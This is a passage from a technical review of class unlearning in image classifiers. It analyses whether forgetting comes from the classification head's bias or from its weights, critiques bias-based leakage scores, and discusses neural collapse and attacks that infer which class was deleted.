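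### Whether real methods depend on the bias

Ordinary unlearning lowers the bias, as the gaps after retraining and retain-only fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 show. Hatami and colleagues used several unlearning methods to remove the cat class from their five-layer network, and found that many made the cat bias strongly negative. They infer that part of the apparent forgetting comes from suppression in the head.

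This evidence is only a correlation, and the small size of the changes suggests that the bias does not play a large role. On CIFAR-10, the scores that Zheng and colleagues publish imply that the seven standard methods left a gap of 0.003 to 0.64 between the average biases of the forgotten and retained classes, while BiasShift left a gap of 15. Zheng and colleagues do not report the smallest constant that would have worked, so this comparison exaggerates the difference, but in the five-layer network even a shift of 5.5 was not enough. If margins in ResNet-18 are at all similar, a fall of 0.1 or even 0.6 in the bias could not by itself make the network stop recognising a class.

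The training settings of Hatami and colleagues also suggest that the bias changed too little to block the class. They ran four of their comparison methods, including SalUn, for ten epochs with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.0001. With batches of 128 images, that is fewer than 4,000 steps. Adam typically moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so the bias could fall by only about 0.4. This limit is approximate because they adjusted the settings for some datasets and networks, but it is far below 5.5. A bias can look strongly negative compared with the other biases and still be too small to block its class.

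The retrained model, which researchers use as the standard for successful unlearning, also has a much lower bias for the missing class, as the gradient predicts. Hatami and colleagues therefore warn that a large negative bias does not show that unlearning succeeded and is not necessarily harmful. The bias is better evidence of which class is missing than of how the method removed it. For most methods tested so far, the forgetting must come mainly from the head's weights or the shared layers.

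### Whether restoring the bias brings the class back

BiasShift and logit masking leave the information recoverable by construction. Adding the constant back in BiasShift, or switching off the mask in logit masking, restores the original model with its original accuracy.

Hatami and colleagues ran the only direct test on another method. Their method weakens the connections through which each layer passes on features specific to the forgotten class, and leaves the biases unchanged. To check that it did not depend on the biases, they shifted those of the unlearned five-layer network by as much as retraining had shifted them. Retain accuracy stayed at 92.4% and forget accuracy at 0.0%, the same as in the retrained model. They conclude that the bias plays no role in how their method forgets.

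The check was almost certain to give this result, because forget accuracy was already zero and lowering the forgotten class's bias cannot raise it or reduce retain accuracy. Only the small shifts in the retained classes' biases could have changed either accuracy. The network before the check gives better support for the conclusion. It still had its original bias for the forgotten class but never predicted that class correctly. For this method, that is in effect the restoration test, and accuracy on the class did not recover. The cause was in the weights, though the test does not show whether it was in those of the head or of the shared layers.

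No published experiment appears to restore the original bias after unlearning with a standard method and then measure forget accuracy again. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Hatami and colleagues report one. In published results for forgetting one CIFAR-10 class, that class's bias changed relative to the average retained class by at most about 0.1 with fine-tuning and about 0.7 with SCRUB. Restoring the bias would change the label only on images where the class's score trails the top score by less than these amounts, so the class should stay forgotten unless many images lie that close to the boundary.

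A more informative experiment would raise the bias step by step beyond its original value, as Hinton and colleagues did for the digit 3, and record accuracy on both the forgotten class and the other classes. Accuracy on the forgotten class alone would be misleading, because a high enough bias makes a network label every image a cat. In the three-class toy network, after suppression through the bias, any cat bias between −2 and 2 labels both the cat photo and the dog photo correctly. After suppression through the weights, with the cat's weight vector changed to (−2, 0, 0), the cat photo needs a bias above 10 to be labeled correctly, but the dog photo is already labeled a cat at 6. No cat bias classifies both photos correctly in this case, although the network's features still separate them perfectly.

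The same sweep on models retrained without the class would be a necessary control. Training without a class pushes its weight vector away from the features of the retained classes, so raising the bias may first assign the label to the images that least resemble those classes. Cat images could be among the first to receive the cat label even in a network that never learned what a cat looks like. Only a recovery clearly better than in retrained models would show that the unlearned head still contained information about the class.

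## Measuring how far forgetting depends on the bias

Zheng and colleagues proposed three scores based on the biases in an unlearned model's classification head. The scores are meant to measure how far a method relies on suppressing the forgotten class's bias, and how easily an attacker could tell from the biases which class is missing. They work reasonably well for measuring the risk from an attacker, but they are poor evidence that a method relies on suppression, because a bias can be unusually low without causing the model to fail on its class.

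### The three metrics

Write $b_F$ for the biases of the forgotten classes and $b_R$ for those of the retained classes. The Bias Stability Coefficient (BSC) compares their averages:

$$\text{BSC} = \frac{1}{1 + |\text{mean}(b_F) - \text{mean}(b_R)|}$$

The Median Bias Gap (MBG) and the Minimal Bias Score (MBS) compare the median and the lowest forgotten bias with the lowest retained one:

$$\text{MBG} = \sigma\big(\text{median}(b_F) - \min(b_R)\big) \qquad \text{MBS} = \sigma\big(\min(b_F) - \min(b_R)\big)$$

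The sigmoid function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and maps 0 to one half. All three scores are percentages, and a higher score means a less conspicuous bias. BSC reaches 100% when the two averages are equal. MBG and MBS are each 50% when the forgotten bias they use equals the lowest retained bias, and below 50% when it is lower. If only one class is forgotten, MBG and MBS are equal.

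Suppose a ten-class model has forgotten three classes. The retained biases are 0.02, 0, −0.03, 0.05, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, with an average of 0.01 and a minimum of −0.03. The forgotten biases are 0, −0.05 and −0.90, with an average of −0.317. The gap between the averages is 0.327, so BSC is 1/1.327, or 75.4%. The median forgotten bias is 0.02 below the lowest retained bias, which gives an MBG of 49.5%. The lowest forgotten bias is 0.87 below the lowest retained bias, which gives an MBS of 29.5%.

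The median therefore hides the one class that stands out. Other values show what else each score can miss:

| Forgotten biases | BSC | MBG | MBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, −0.05, −0.90 | 75.4% | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| 0, −0.05, −15 | 16.6% | 49.5% | 0.00003% |
| 0.93, 0, −0.90 | 100% | 50.7% | 29.5% |

Lowering the third bias to −15 does not change MBG. In the last row, a high bias and a low bias cancel out in the average, so BSC is perfect and only MBS reflects the low bias.

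### The published scores

BSC can be converted back into the gap between the averages, which is easier to interpret. With BSC in percent, the gap is 100/BSC − 1. These are the results for forgetting one class of CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18:

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | BSC (%) | Gap | MBG and MBS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.20 | 97.09 | 0.03 | 51.08 |
| Retrained | 0.00 | 86.29 | 0.16 | 46.51 |
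| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.00 | 93.29 | 0.07 | 48.52 |
| NegGrad+ | 8.10 | 87.45 | 0.14 | 46.81 |
| Random labelling | 0.00 | 95.41 | 0.05 | 49.07 |
| SalUn | 0.00 | 94.48 | 0.06 | 48.90 |
| SCRUB | 0.00 | 61.08 | 0.64 | 35.03 |
| UNSIR | 2.90 | 96.76 | 0.03 | 51.16 |
| SSD | 38.76 | 99.50 | 0.005 | 50.46 |
| BiasShift | 0.00 | 6.26 | 15 | close to 0 |

(For BiasShift the paper gives an MBG of 0.000319%, about ten times what a gap of 15 implies. Either value is practically zero.)

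In the other five settings, the BSC scores correspond to these gaps:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 3 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.006 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| Retrained | 0.188 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | 0.097 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.166 | 0.141 | 0.045 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
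| Random labelling | 0.122 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| SalUn | 0.170 | 0.035 | 0.036 | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| SCRUB | 0.625 | 0.173 | 0.048 | 0.196 | 0.065 |
| UNSIR | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.067 | 0.016 |
| SSD | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| BiasShift | 15 | 25 | 20 | 25 | 25 |

Zheng and colleagues conclude from the scores that existing methods depend on bias suppression to different degrees. The scores show that the methods leave gaps of different sizes, but whether a gap contributes to the forgetting depends on its size relative to the differences between logits.

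### Why a gap of 0.16 is a trace and not a cause

Lowering a class's logit by $g$ divides its odds against any other class by $e^g$. The retrained model's gap of 0.16 divides the odds by 1.17. If the model would otherwise give a photo a 60% probability of "cat" and 40% of "dog", the gap changes this to 56% and 44%, and the label stays "cat". The gap can change the label only where "cat" would have led by less than 54% to 46%. SCRUB's gap of 0.64 roughly halves the odds, enough to change the label where "cat" would have led by up to 65% to 35%, and BiasShift's gap divides the odds by more than three million.

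A gap of 0.16 could bring forget accuracy from 93.2% to zero only if the original network had scored the correct class barely above the next one for nearly all the images it recognised.

Comparing the datasets leads to the same conclusion. When a model is retrained without one class, its gap is 0.16 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.02 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and its forget accuracy is zero on all three. The gap shrinks because a new network with 200 classes initially gives each class a probability of about 0.5%, compared with 10% for ten classes, so early training steps lower the absent class's bias much less.

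Some methods reach zero forget accuracy with no meaningful gap. On one class of Tiny-ImageNet, random labelling and SalUn left a smaller gap than the original model had. SSD reached zero on both CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet with gaps of at most 0.0002. So a low bias isn't necessary for complete forgetting, and the retrained model's low bias is probably a by-product of training without the class.

### What the scores reward

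The original model has forgotten nothing, yet it has the second-highest BSC in the CIFAR-10 table. SSD has the highest, although it still recognises 38.76% of the forgotten class and lowers retain accuracy from 95.53% to 85.24%. The retrained model, the usual reference for successful unlearning, scores below every standard method except SCRUB. Ranking methods by BSC would therefore place SSD above retraining, even though SSD failed to unlearn the class.

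Zheng and colleagues partly guard against this by presenting the scores as a supplement to accuracy. But the retrained model has the right accuracies and still scores poorly, so combining the scores with accuracy doesn't solve that problem. A fairer target would be the retrained model's own gap, preferably with a range from several training runs, since the paper doesn't report how much results vary between runs.

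The scores also miss suppression that happens outside the bias. Logit masking changes no parameters, so a masked model would score the same as the original. Some heads have no bias terms, including the one Gao and colleagues use for their mathematical analysis of unlearning in the last layer. In such a head, only the weights can block the class. Setting the absent biases to zero would give it a BSC of 100% and an MBG of 50%, however completely it suppressed the class.

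*Delete and Retain* (2025), which covers unlearning for document classifiers, is another exception. It also uses a linear head without biases, and after changing the weights it disables the deleted class's output before release so that nobody downstream can select that class. The disabled output already shows which class was deleted, so a bias score adds no information.

A more technical weakness is that the scores depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every weight and bias in the head changes the model's confidence but none of its predicted labels. It also doubles the gap, which would lower the retrained model's BSC on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 76%. The scores are therefore unreliable for comparing datasets or architectures, even when the predicted labels show similar patterns.

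### Whether the head reveals the forgotten class

The scores are more useful for the privacy question. If one class is forgotten, an MBG below 50% means that class has the lowest bias in the head. An attacker who knows that one class is missing can then identify it by picking the class with the lowest bias.

The eight models tested are the retrained one and one from each of the seven standard methods. By this test, the guess succeeds on CIFAR-10 against all of them except UNSIR and SSD. On CIFAR-100 it succeeds against the retrained model, NegGrad+ and SCRUB, and on Tiny-ImageNet against NegGrad+ and SCRUB. When three classes are forgotten, an MBS below 50% means that one of them has the lowest bias. This was the case for six of the eight models on CIFAR-10, six on CIFAR-100 and three on Tiny-ImageNet.

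An attacker who doesn't know whether anything was deleted has a harder task, because some class always has the lowest bias. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model's bias for the forgotten class was only 0.01 below the next lowest. How suspicious a gap looks depends on how widely the retained biases vary, which none of the scores takes into account. In the worked example, the retained biases have a standard deviation of 0.024. The bias of −0.90 is an obvious outlier at 37 standard deviations below their average, while −0.05 is 2.4 below and might pass unnoticed. Dividing the gap by this standard deviation would measure leakage better, and the result would not change if all logits were rescaled.

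Retraining also seems to leave the forgotten classes with nearly equal biases. In the three-class settings, the retrained model's MBG and MBS agree to two decimals on all three datasets (both are 45.58% on CIFAR-10), so the median and lowest forgotten biases differ by less than 0.001. This is plausible because nothing in the training data distinguishes one absent class from another. In a head with only ten classes, two nearly identical low biases would be a further clue that those classes were absent from training.

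Normal-looking biases do not guarantee that the deletion stays secret. In *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, largely the same team (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who have only the unlearned model. One group of attacks uses small sets of images to train new heads on the unlearned network's frozen features, then compares their parameters with those of the unlearned head. A head trained on the forgotten class should resemble the unlearned head less. Against models retrained without one class, these attacks had average success rates of 90% to 94% over four image datasets, higher than against any of the four approximate methods.

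Those rates overstate how well the attacks work. The paper defines success as the share of classes that the attacker correctly sorts into forgotten and retained, and compares it with 50% for random guessing. But if one class in ten is missing, an attacker who calls every class retained scores 90%. The results for three missing classes are more convincing, since calling every class retained would score 70% and the attacks on retrained models scored 90% to 96%.

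Another attack in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* needs no images. It starts from random noise and uses the model's gradients to adjust the input to maximize the model's confidence in a chosen class. The confidence it reaches is lower for forgotten classes than for retained ones. In models retrained without one class, the attack correctly identified 99.75% or 100% of classes as forgotten or retained, depending on how it separated high from low confidence. A version that could only query the model averaged about 77%, which is worse than calling every class retained.

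An attacker who has images of every class needs none of these techniques. As *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning* points out, they can feed the images to the model and see which class it never recognises. Images of cats and trucks are easy to find. The bias leak matters most when the images are private, as they might be in a face recogniser where each class is one person, and when the attacker can read the head's parameters.

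Access to the original model makes the attack even easier. *Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) inferred the deleted label by comparing the original and unlearned models' confidence on a few test inputs. It found that approximate methods generally leak more about the label than exact ones such as retraining. In the attacks on a single model's head parameters, retraining leaked more than approximate methods, so how much retraining leaks depends on what the attacker has. An attacker with both heads could also compare each bias with its earlier value, so ordinary variation between classes would no longer hide a small fall.

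### The bias depends on the origin of the feature space

Even as a description of one network, the division between weights and bias is partly arbitrary. For any fixed vector $\mu$,

$$w \cdot \phi + b = w \cdot (\phi - \mu) + (b + w \cdot \mu)$$

If a network subtracts $\mu$ from its features and changes its bias from $b$ to $b + w \cdot \mu$, its output for each image stays the same. Moving the origin therefore changes the biases and the scores without changing the model's behaviour.

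In the toy network with the classes cat, dog and truck, the average of the cat photo's features (3, 1, 0) and the dog photo's features (1, 3, 0) is (2, 2, 0). Moving the origin there has these effects:

| Toy network | Biases for cat, dog, truck | BSC | Biases after moving the origin | BSC after moving the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | 4, 4, −2 | 25% |
| Suppression through the bias | −10, 0, 0 | 9% | −6, 4, −2 | 13% |
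| Suppression through the weights | 0, 0, 0 | 100% | −4, 4, −2 | 17% |

The network that suppresses cats through its weights has a perfect BSC in the first set of coordinates and a very low one in the second. A change of coordinates can also raise BSC. With the origin at (5, 0, 0), the network whose cat bias was lowered by 10 has biases of 0, 5 and −5, so the retained average is 0 and BSC is 100%.

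Neither origin is uniquely correct. ResNet-18's features are never negative, so a class's ordinary bias is its logit for a hypothetical image with no active features. If $\mu$ is the average feature vector of a set of images, the new bias is the class's average logit on that set. The new bias is easier to interpret, but its value depends on whether the set contains retained images, forgotten images or both.

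Economists have the same problem when they use regressions to work out how much of the wage gap between two groups comes from the constant in the wage equation and how much from each characteristic, such as schooling. Oaxaca and Ransom (1999), in *Identification in Detailed Wage Decompositions*, showed that when characteristics are recorded as categories, their separate contributions to the unexplained part of the gap depend on which category is the reference. They note a similar problem for continuous variables.

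### Accounting for the change in margin

A better measure of dependence would start from what decides the label: the margin between the forgotten class and its strongest rival. The following accounting is not in the papers on unlearning, but it follows directly from the formula for the logit. Let $c$ be the forgotten class and $r$ the rival, and write $\Delta$ for a value after unlearning minus the value before. If the features stay fixed, the margin on an image changes by

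$$\Delta m(x) = \Delta w_c \cdot \phi(x) - \Delta w_r \cdot \phi(x) + (\Delta b_c - \Delta b_r)$$

The terms give the contributions of the forgotten class's weights, the rival class's weights and the two biases. If a different class becomes the strongest rival, one can track the margin against that class from the start.

Take the toy network's cat photo again, with logits of 6 for cat and 4 for dog, and suppose that unlearning makes these invented changes:

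| Part of the head | Before | After | Effect on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat weights | (2, 0, 0) | (0.8, −0.4, 0) | −4.0 |
| Dog weights | (1, 1, 0) | (1.2, 1.1, 0) | −0.7 |
| Cat and dog biases | 0 and 0 | −0.2 and 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | margin 2 | margin −3 | −5.0 |

The cat weights account for 80% of the fall, the dog weights for 14% and the biases for only 6%. Even so, if the truck bias stays at 0, the model's BSC is 80%, lower than the retrained ResNet-18's 86%.

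We can also use the accounting to predict the effect of restoring each part. Putting back both biases would raise the margin only to −2.7, and putting back the dog weights would raise it only to −2.3, so in either case the model would still label the photo a dog. Putting back the cat weights would raise the margin to 1, and the model would label the photo a cat again.

The label changes only when the margin crosses zero, so a term's share of the fall in the margin can differ from its share of the forgetting. On a cat photo with an original margin of 0.2, a fall of 0.3 from the biases would have been enough by itself to change the label. A full report would therefore give both the size of each term and the forget accuracy after restoring each part alone. Zheng and colleagues report biases but not the changes in the weight vectors, so these figures cannot be calculated from their published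 results. The calculation would suit their two redistribution methods well, because both freeze the feature extractor.

Moving the origin also changes the split between the bias and the weights. With the origin at (2, 2, 0), the bias term in the example changes from −0.3 to −4.1, or 82% of the total, and the weights contribute only −0.9. The margin of cat over dog fell by 5.0 on the cat photo and by 3.2 on the dog photo, an average of 4.1. The bias term is now this average fall, and the weight term is the cat photo's additional fall beyond the average.

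This suggests asking whether unlearning lowers the class's score on all images or specifically on images of the class. The question does not depend on coordinates, and answering it requires only logits measured on a stated set of images. The answer describes the block better than dividing it into weights and biases does, but it cannot show which parameters an experimenter would have to restore.

### When the features change too

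Most unlearning methods also train the shared layers. Write $d = w_c - w_r$ for the difference between the two weight vectors before unlearning. The change in margin then has four terms:

$$\Delta m(x) = \Delta d \cdot \phi + d \cdot \Delta\phi + \Delta d \cdot \Delta\phi + (\Delta b_c - \Delta b_r)$$

The first term is the effect of the new weights on the old features, and the second is the effect of the new features under the old weights. The third term arises only when both the weights and the features change. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021), which discusses the same term in economics, compares it to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so the pleasure of drinking it cannot be credited to either.

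Suppose that the weights and biases change as before and that the cat photo's features also become (1, 3, 0), the same as the dog photo's. The margin falls from 2 to −5.2. The biases again contribute −0.3, which leaves −6.9 to divide between the weights and the features:

| Method of division | Weights | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Change the weights first | −4.7 | −2.2 |
| Change the features first | −2.9 | −4.0 |
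| Average of the two orders | −3.8 | −3.1 |

The head looks mainly responsible when the weights are changed first, but the shared layers do when the order is reversed. In *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026) studied such reversals in comparisons between groups, such as death rates in two hospitals. They found that large datasets and modern machine learning do not automatically prevent these reversals, and they advise researchers to always report both directions.

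Averaging the results from the two orders gives a single answer. Koh (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups*, derives this average from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among the contributors by averaging what each adds over all possible orders. The parts always add up to the total, and neither factor gets priority. But in the example the average doesn't show that the two orders disagree, so it should accompany both results.

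The feature terms make sense only if each feature plays the same role before and after. That is a reasonable assumption for a short fine-tuning run, but not for a model retrained from scratch, because feature 17 in one network has no connection with feature 17 in another. Subtracting their feature vectors would produce large terms only because the features are arranged differently. The accounting can therefore compare an unlearned model with its original, but comparing it with a retrained model requires measures that do not depend on feature order, such as the accuracy of a linear probe.

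## What happens to the other weights in the classification head

With most unlearning methods, the bias changes too little to explain the forgetting, so changes to the head's weights or the shared layers must cause it. Gao and colleagues studied the weights by working out what unlearning does to the head of an idealised network, and by running the usual methods on real networks while training only the head.

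### Neural collapse

The idealised network satisfies neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It emerges in a classifier's features and head when training continues after the training error has come close to zero. Write $\mu_k$ for the average feature vector of class $k$ and $\mu_G$ for the average of all these class means. Neural collapse has four properties:

- Within each class, the features of all training images shrink towards the class mean.
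- Measured from $\mu_G$, the class means have equal lengths and point as far away from each other as possible. With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two is $-1/(K-1)$, which is −0.5 for three classes (an angle of 120 degrees) and −0.11 for ten.
- Each class's weight vector points in the same direction as its mean.
- The head gives each image the label of the nearest class mean.

Gao and colleagues measure the third property with a score called NC3, the distance between the two directions:

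$$\text{NC3}_k = \left\| \frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|} - \frac{\mu_k - \mu_G}{\|\mu_k - \mu_G\|} \right\|$$

NC3 is 0 if a class's weight vector points at the class mean, 1.41 if the two are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. When Gao and colleagues unlearned one class of CIFAR-10, NC3 stayed almost the same for the retained classes and rose for the forgotten one. The forgotten images still formed a cluster, but the head no longer had a weight vector pointing at it.

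NC3 does not depend on the bias or the length of the weight vector, so it does not change when BiasShift brings forget accuracy to zero by subtracting a constant from the bias alone. The bias scores are also limited, because they do not take the weights into account.

Real networks come close to the fourth property. In the original models of Gao and colleagues, labelling test images by the nearest class mean gave 94.00% accuracy on the retained classes of CIFAR-10, compared with 93.98% for the head. On Tiny-ImageNet the figures were 64.65% and 65.27%. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) made a similar comparison on training images, and in one pretrained model the two accuracies differed by 0.0004. According to that paper, methods that use head weights in place of class means are limited by how closely the model fits the pattern.

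### A weight vector that points the wrong way

Proposition 1 of Gao and colleagues concerns NegGrad, which raises the loss on the forgotten class while lowering it on the others. It assumes a head without bias terms, class means that satisfy neural collapse with $\mu_G = 0$, and features that stay fixed during unlearning. All images of a class then have the same features, so the loss depends only on the class means:

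$$L = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k} \ell_i - \ell_k + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|W\|^2$$

Here $k$ is the forgotten class, $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on the mean of class $i$, and the last term is weight decay, which penalises large head weights $W$.

At a minimum, weight decay exactly balances the rest of the gradient. Let $r$ be the probability that the model gives the forgotten class on that class's own mean, and $q$ the probability that it gives the forgotten class on the mean of a retained class. By symmetry, $q$ is the same for every retained class. The balance for the forgotten class's weight vector is then

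$$\lambda w_k = -(1-r)\mu_k - \frac{q}{K-1}\sum_{i \neq k}\mu_i = -\left(1 - r - \frac{q}{K-1}\right)\mu_k$$

The second step uses the fact that the class means add up to zero, so the retained ones add up to $-\mu_k$. The weight vector ends up pointing directly away from the class it used to detect. The retained classes' vectors change too, because raising the loss on forgotten images means raising the other classes' scores on them. The proposition states both results as

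$$w_k = -(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k \qquad w_i \propto \alpha\mu_i + \beta\mu_k$$

with $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose there are ten classes whose means have length 1, and each weight vector equals its class's mean before unlearning. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9, $\beta$ 0.2 and $\gamma$ 0.5, and treat the proportionality as an equality. The logits change as follows:

| Image | Class | Logit before | Logit after |
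|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten class's mean | Forgotten class | 1 | −0.5 |
| Forgotten class's mean | Each retained class | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| A retained class's mean | The correct class | 1 | 0.88 |
| A retained class's mean | Each other retained class | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| A retained class's mean | Forgotten class | −0.11 | 0.06 |

The forgotten class now has the lowest score on its own images, so the model never labels them correctly. NC3 rises from 0 to its maximum of 2 for the forgotten class, but only to 0.22 for the retained classes. As a side effect, the forgotten class's score on retained images also rises (last row), because the retained means point slightly away from $\mu_k$, so a vector that points away from $\mu_k$ points slightly towards them.

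This side effect limits how literally one can take the proposition. The balance equation gives $\lambda w_k$ and not $w_k$, so the true length of the vector is $(1-\gamma)/\lambda$, which is very large for ordinary settings of weight decay. Gao and colleagues derive zero forget accuracy by comparing angles, where length does not matter, but a real head compares dot products. Carrying their equations further gives the forgotten class's lead over the correct class on a retained mean:

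$$z_k - z_i = \frac{K(p - r)}{(K-1)^2\lambda}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the correct class on that mean. If the model has forgotten class $k$, $r$ is close to zero and the lead is positive, so the model would label retained images as the forgotten class. This happens because the loss weights the forgotten class as heavily as all the retained classes together. If each of ten classes has equal weight and the weight decay is 0.0005, the same equations give the correct class the highest probability, about 88%.

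Practical runs stop long before reaching such a minimum. Gao and colleagues ran NegGrad+ for three epochs (passes through the data) and capped the size of the gradients. The proposition is therefore more reliable for the direction the weights move than for where they end up, and the rise in NC3 on CIFAR-10 is consistent with that direction.

### Whether the added component counts as relocation

Each retained class's weight vector gains a component along $\mu_k$, but two calculations suggest that this is not information about the forgotten class moving to other parameters.

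Adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all logits on an image by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. In the example, subtracting $0.2\mu_k$ from all ten weight vectors leaves the retained classes with $0.9\mu_i$ and the forgotten class with $-0.7\mu_k$, without changing the model's predictions. The $0.2\mu_k$ component in the retained vectors is therefore equivalent to subtracting another $0.2\mu_k$ from the forgotten class's vector. It can be part of a shift of the forgetting effect, but how much of the effect is attributed to each class's weights depends on an arbitrary choice, much like the split between weights and bias.

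The nine retained vectors add up to $-\mu_k$ in the original head and $0.9\mu_k$ in the unlearned head, so someone who had only those vectors could compute the forgotten class's direction both before and after unlearning. The forgotten class's own vector also still contains the direction, with its sign reversed. Multiplying that vector by −1 gives the class a logit of 0.5 on its own mean, against 0.1 for the others, so the model recognises the class again. This is suppression, because the features have not changed and the head still contains the class's direction.

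In a real network, the added components differ between classes. A NegGrad step on a forgotten image $x$ adds $\eta\,p_j(x)\,\phi(x)$ to the weights of each retained class $j$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The class the model considers most likely after the correct one therefore gains the most. In the idealised network, all nine retained classes tie, so the proposition does not predict which of them the network will assign the forgotten images to.

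*POUR* (2025) describes an edit that projects the forgotten class's direction out of both the features and the retained weight vectors. Under neural collapse, forgotten images then have features close to zero, so every retained class scores about zero on them and gets the same probability. But the retained classes' means are still away from zero, so a linear probe with bias terms could still pick out the forgotten images as those near the origin.

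### Training only the head

Gao and colleagues compared training the whole network, as is usual, with training only the head. They used ResNet-18 and averaged over several choices of forgotten classes, including each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn. The table gives test accuracies in percent. SVD suppresses directions in the network's layers that matter for the forgotten class, and it involves no further training.

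| Method | Part changed | CIFAR-10, 1 class: retain | CIFAR-10, 1 class: forget | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: retain | CIFAR-100, 10 classes: forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-only fine-tuning | Whole network | 94.26 | 47.67 | 74.53 | 64.96 |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | Head | 93.20 | 0.00 | 73.51 | 0.00 |
| NegGrad+ | Whole network | 92.85 | 0.00 | 70.80 | 0.28 |
| NegGrad+ | Head | 93.08 | 0.00 | 66.85 | 0.00 |
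| Random labelling | Whole network | 92.93 | 0.00 | 72.19 | 0.00 |
| Random labelling | Head | 93.39 | 0.00 | 74.09 | 2.32 |
| SalUn | Whole network | 93.19 | 0.00 | 72.92 | 0.06 |
| SalUn | Head | 93.38 | 0.00 | 73.98 | 4.18 |
| SVD | Whole network | 92.02 | 0.00 | 73.10 | 55.56 |
| SVD | Head | 93.53 | 0.01 | 74.13 | 50.56 |
| SCRUB | Whole network | 91.37 | 0.00 | 74.56 | 0.32 |
| SCRUB | Head | 93.12 | 0.00 | 74.01 | 0.00 |
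| UNSIR | Whole network | 91.84 | 0.48 | 73.58 | 14.58 |
| UNSIR | Head | 94.48 | 0.00 | 74.27 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, every method brought forget accuracy to practically zero by changing the head alone, and retain accuracy was usually slightly higher than after changing the whole network. The features in these runs were identical to the original model's, so changing the head was sufficient for the forgetting. These runs do not show whether the same methods rely on the head when they can also change the shared layers, although the rise in NC3 suggests that the head plays a large part.

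Retain-only fine-tuning is the exception. When it updated the whole network, it left forget accuracy at 47.67%, with a standard deviation of 29 points across classes. Zheng and colleagues report 0% for the same method, dataset and architecture. The papers differ in how much they trained. Gao and colleagues used three epochs (about 1,060 steps) at a learning rate of 0.001. Zheng and colleagues do not state their number of epochs or learning rate, but their run took 10% as long as retraining, which would be about 20 epochs if they retrained for 200, as Gao and colleagues did.

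Duration may not be the whole explanation, because forget accuracy also reached 0% in their run with three forgotten classes, which took less than 3% as long as retraining. Their learning rate was probably also higher. Fine-tuning lowered retain accuracy from 95.53% to 93.93% in their one-class run but raised it slightly for Gao and colleagues, as one would expect from gentler training.

A third result makes it unlikely that the choice of class explains the difference. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, fine-tuned for 20 epochs and averaged the results over all ten classes. Forget accuracy was 0%, but retain accuracy fell from 94.74% to 85.60%. Whether retain-only fine-tuning "forgets" a class seems to depend mostly on how far it moves the network, so reporting the method without its settings gives little information.

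Gao and colleagues list no separate settings for their head-only runs, so larger steps could also account for part of the difference between 47.67% for the whole network and 0% for the head.

### Moving the effect from the bias to the weights

The two redistribution methods of Zheng and colleagues train only the head and aim to avoid leaving an unusually low bias.

The Two-Stage Bias Gradient Reversal Mechanism (TS-BGRM) first trains briefly on images of the forgotten class with their correct labels. Ordinary training would raise that class's bias by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ at each step, where $p_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class. TS-BGRM reverses the sign of this one gradient, so the bias falls by the same amount, but it updates the weights and the other biases as usual. The retained classes' biases therefore fall too, since none of them is the correct class. In the second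 stage, TS-BGRM trains the head normally on retained images to repair its accuracy on them.

An ablation, TS-BGM, has the same two stages without the reversal. These are the results on CIFAR-10, where the bias gap is the difference between the average biases of the forgotten and retained classes, and BSC is the score that reaches 100% when the gap is zero:

| Model | 1 class: retain accuracy | 1 class: BSC | 1 class: gap | 3 classes: retain accuracy | 3 classes: BSC | 3 classes: gap |
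|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.53% | 97.09% | 0.030 | 96.20% | 99.43% | 0.006 |
| Head-only fine-tuning | 95.98% | 88.91% | 0.125 | 95.98% | 86.29% | 0.159 |
| TS-BGM | 95.96% | 86.39% | 0.158 | 96.65% | 77.33% | 0.293 |
| TS-BGRM | 96.70% | 97.22% | 0.029 | 96.70% | 99.56% | 0.004 |
| LB-HR | 95.89% | 97.01% | 0.031 | 97.11% | 92.62% | 0.080 |

All four edited models have a forget accuracy of 0%. With three forgotten classes, the reversal shrinks the bias gap from 0.293 to 0.004, while retain accuracy differs by only 0.05 points. The gap after TS-BGRM is about as small as in the original model, so the bias cannot be blocking the classes. The features are unchanged, so the head's weight vectors must be blocking them. TS-BGRM therefore shifts the forgetting effect to the weight vectors and suppresses the classes completely. Putting the original head back would restore the original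 model.

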